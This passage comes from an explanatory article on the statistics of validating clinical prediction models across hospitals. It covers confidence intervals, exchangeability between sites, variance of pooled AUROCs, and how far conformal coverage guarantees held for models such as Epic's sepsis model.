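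This kind of confidence interval measures only sampling error, which is how much the AUROC would vary across different samples of test patients from the same distribution. With 30,450 test images, that variation is small, so the interval is narrow. The network's performance in Indiana does not affect the interval's width.

The deterioration model's interval did best, probably because Patel and colleagues combined Epic's results from three sites with a method that allows for differences between sites, and the sites evidently differed enough to make the interval wide. They used the same method for the end-of-life model, but its three sites gave nearly identical results, so the interval was narrow and missed all three later results.

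### Hospitals as the unit of sampling

Similar results at three hospitals are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a fourth. The earlier calculation for 19 tested hospitals works for any number m. If the next hospital is exchangeable with the tested ones, the probability that the model scores lower there than at all of them is at most 1/(m + 1). This bound is 25% for three hospitals, 10% for nine and 5% for 19.

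The conformal rule also applies when hospitals take the place of patients. Just as three calibration patients are too few to support a 95% prediction set, three tested hospitals are too few to support a 95% lower limit on the next hospital's score. This is true however many patients each hospital has.

The arithmetic of averages leads to the same conclusion. If the true AUROC varies between hospitals with standard deviation τ, and each of m hospitals tests n patients, the variance of the average result is roughly

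τ²/m + σ²/(mn),

where σ² reflects the variation between patients. Testing more patients per hospital shrinks only the second term. At the nine hospitals in one network that tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The largest hospital contributed 233,875 encounters, and its interval is 0.54 to 0.55. None of the other eight scored within it.

The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model can be misread in the same way. Its interval of 0.61 to 0.70 is for the average hospital, and five of the eleven pooled results fall outside it. If the hospitals' true AUROCs are normally distributed, a rough 95% range for a tenth hospital in the network would be 0.49 to 0.82.

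Exchangeability between hospitals is also an assumption, and the sepsis results cast some doubt on it. If all three of Epic's own sites scored above 0.72, as the published interval suggests, they beat all eleven later results. If the 14 hospitals were exchangeable, the probability that those three would score highest is one in 364. But the eleven results come from only two health systems, so it may be fairer to compare two systems with Epic's three sites, which raises the probability to one in ten. Chance could then explain the gap, as could the differences in how Epic and the auditors defined and timed sepsis.

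### Whether the guarantee failed or its readers did

Researchers who measured these shortfalls mostly defend the mathematics. Eniolade attributes the collapse in Boston to patients who were not exchangeable with those in Vellore, rather than to the conformal method. Shukla and colleagues conclude the same from their recalibration test, in which the method came close to its target once it used the right patients. On this view, a guarantee applies only when its assumptions are met, so a shortfall where they fail does not disprove it, and it can still hold for one site and period. Olsson and colleagues consider exchangeability reasonable for patients from one hospital's catchment area but doubtful across different health care settings. The same reasoning applies to Hoeffding's bound and other guarantees that assume a fixed distribution.

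The objection is that a hospital cannot check the condition before adopting a model, because it has no outcomes for the patients it will use the model on. Unlabelled records are not enough to show whether the condition holds. The developer's checks may not help either, since in the business data, coverage near the target on validation data did not predict later coverage. In the sepsis study, the gene model and the process-score model had the same 90% guarantee and almost the same AUROC, but one achieved 56% and the other 91%, so a hospital could not have used the guarantee to tell them apart.

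Both sides accept the theorem, and both make correct claims. The defence explains why coverage fell, but a hospital that reads "guaranteed 90% coverage" still needs to know whether the figure applies to its own patients, and the guarantee alone does not establish that. Stating which hospitals and dates the calibration patients came from would at least make clear the condition on which the guarantee depends.

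A hospital can check the guarantee once it knows some patients' outcomes, and a large failure shows up quickly. If coverage is 90%, a check of 20 patients will find six or more misses only about 1% of the time. If coverage is 56%, as it was for the gene model, the same check will find that many about 93% of the time. Smaller failures take more patients to detect, and distinguishing 85% from 90% with reasonable confidence requires about 250. If the outcome is rare, the hospital also has to check coverage separately among the patients who have it, or it could miss a failure like the one among the intensive care deaths.

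Some methods adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. In the business data, one restored the target coverage after the pandemic began, but its prediction sets became much less informative. The method also needs outcomes soon after each prediction, which hospitals have for deaths in intensive care but not for five-year survival.
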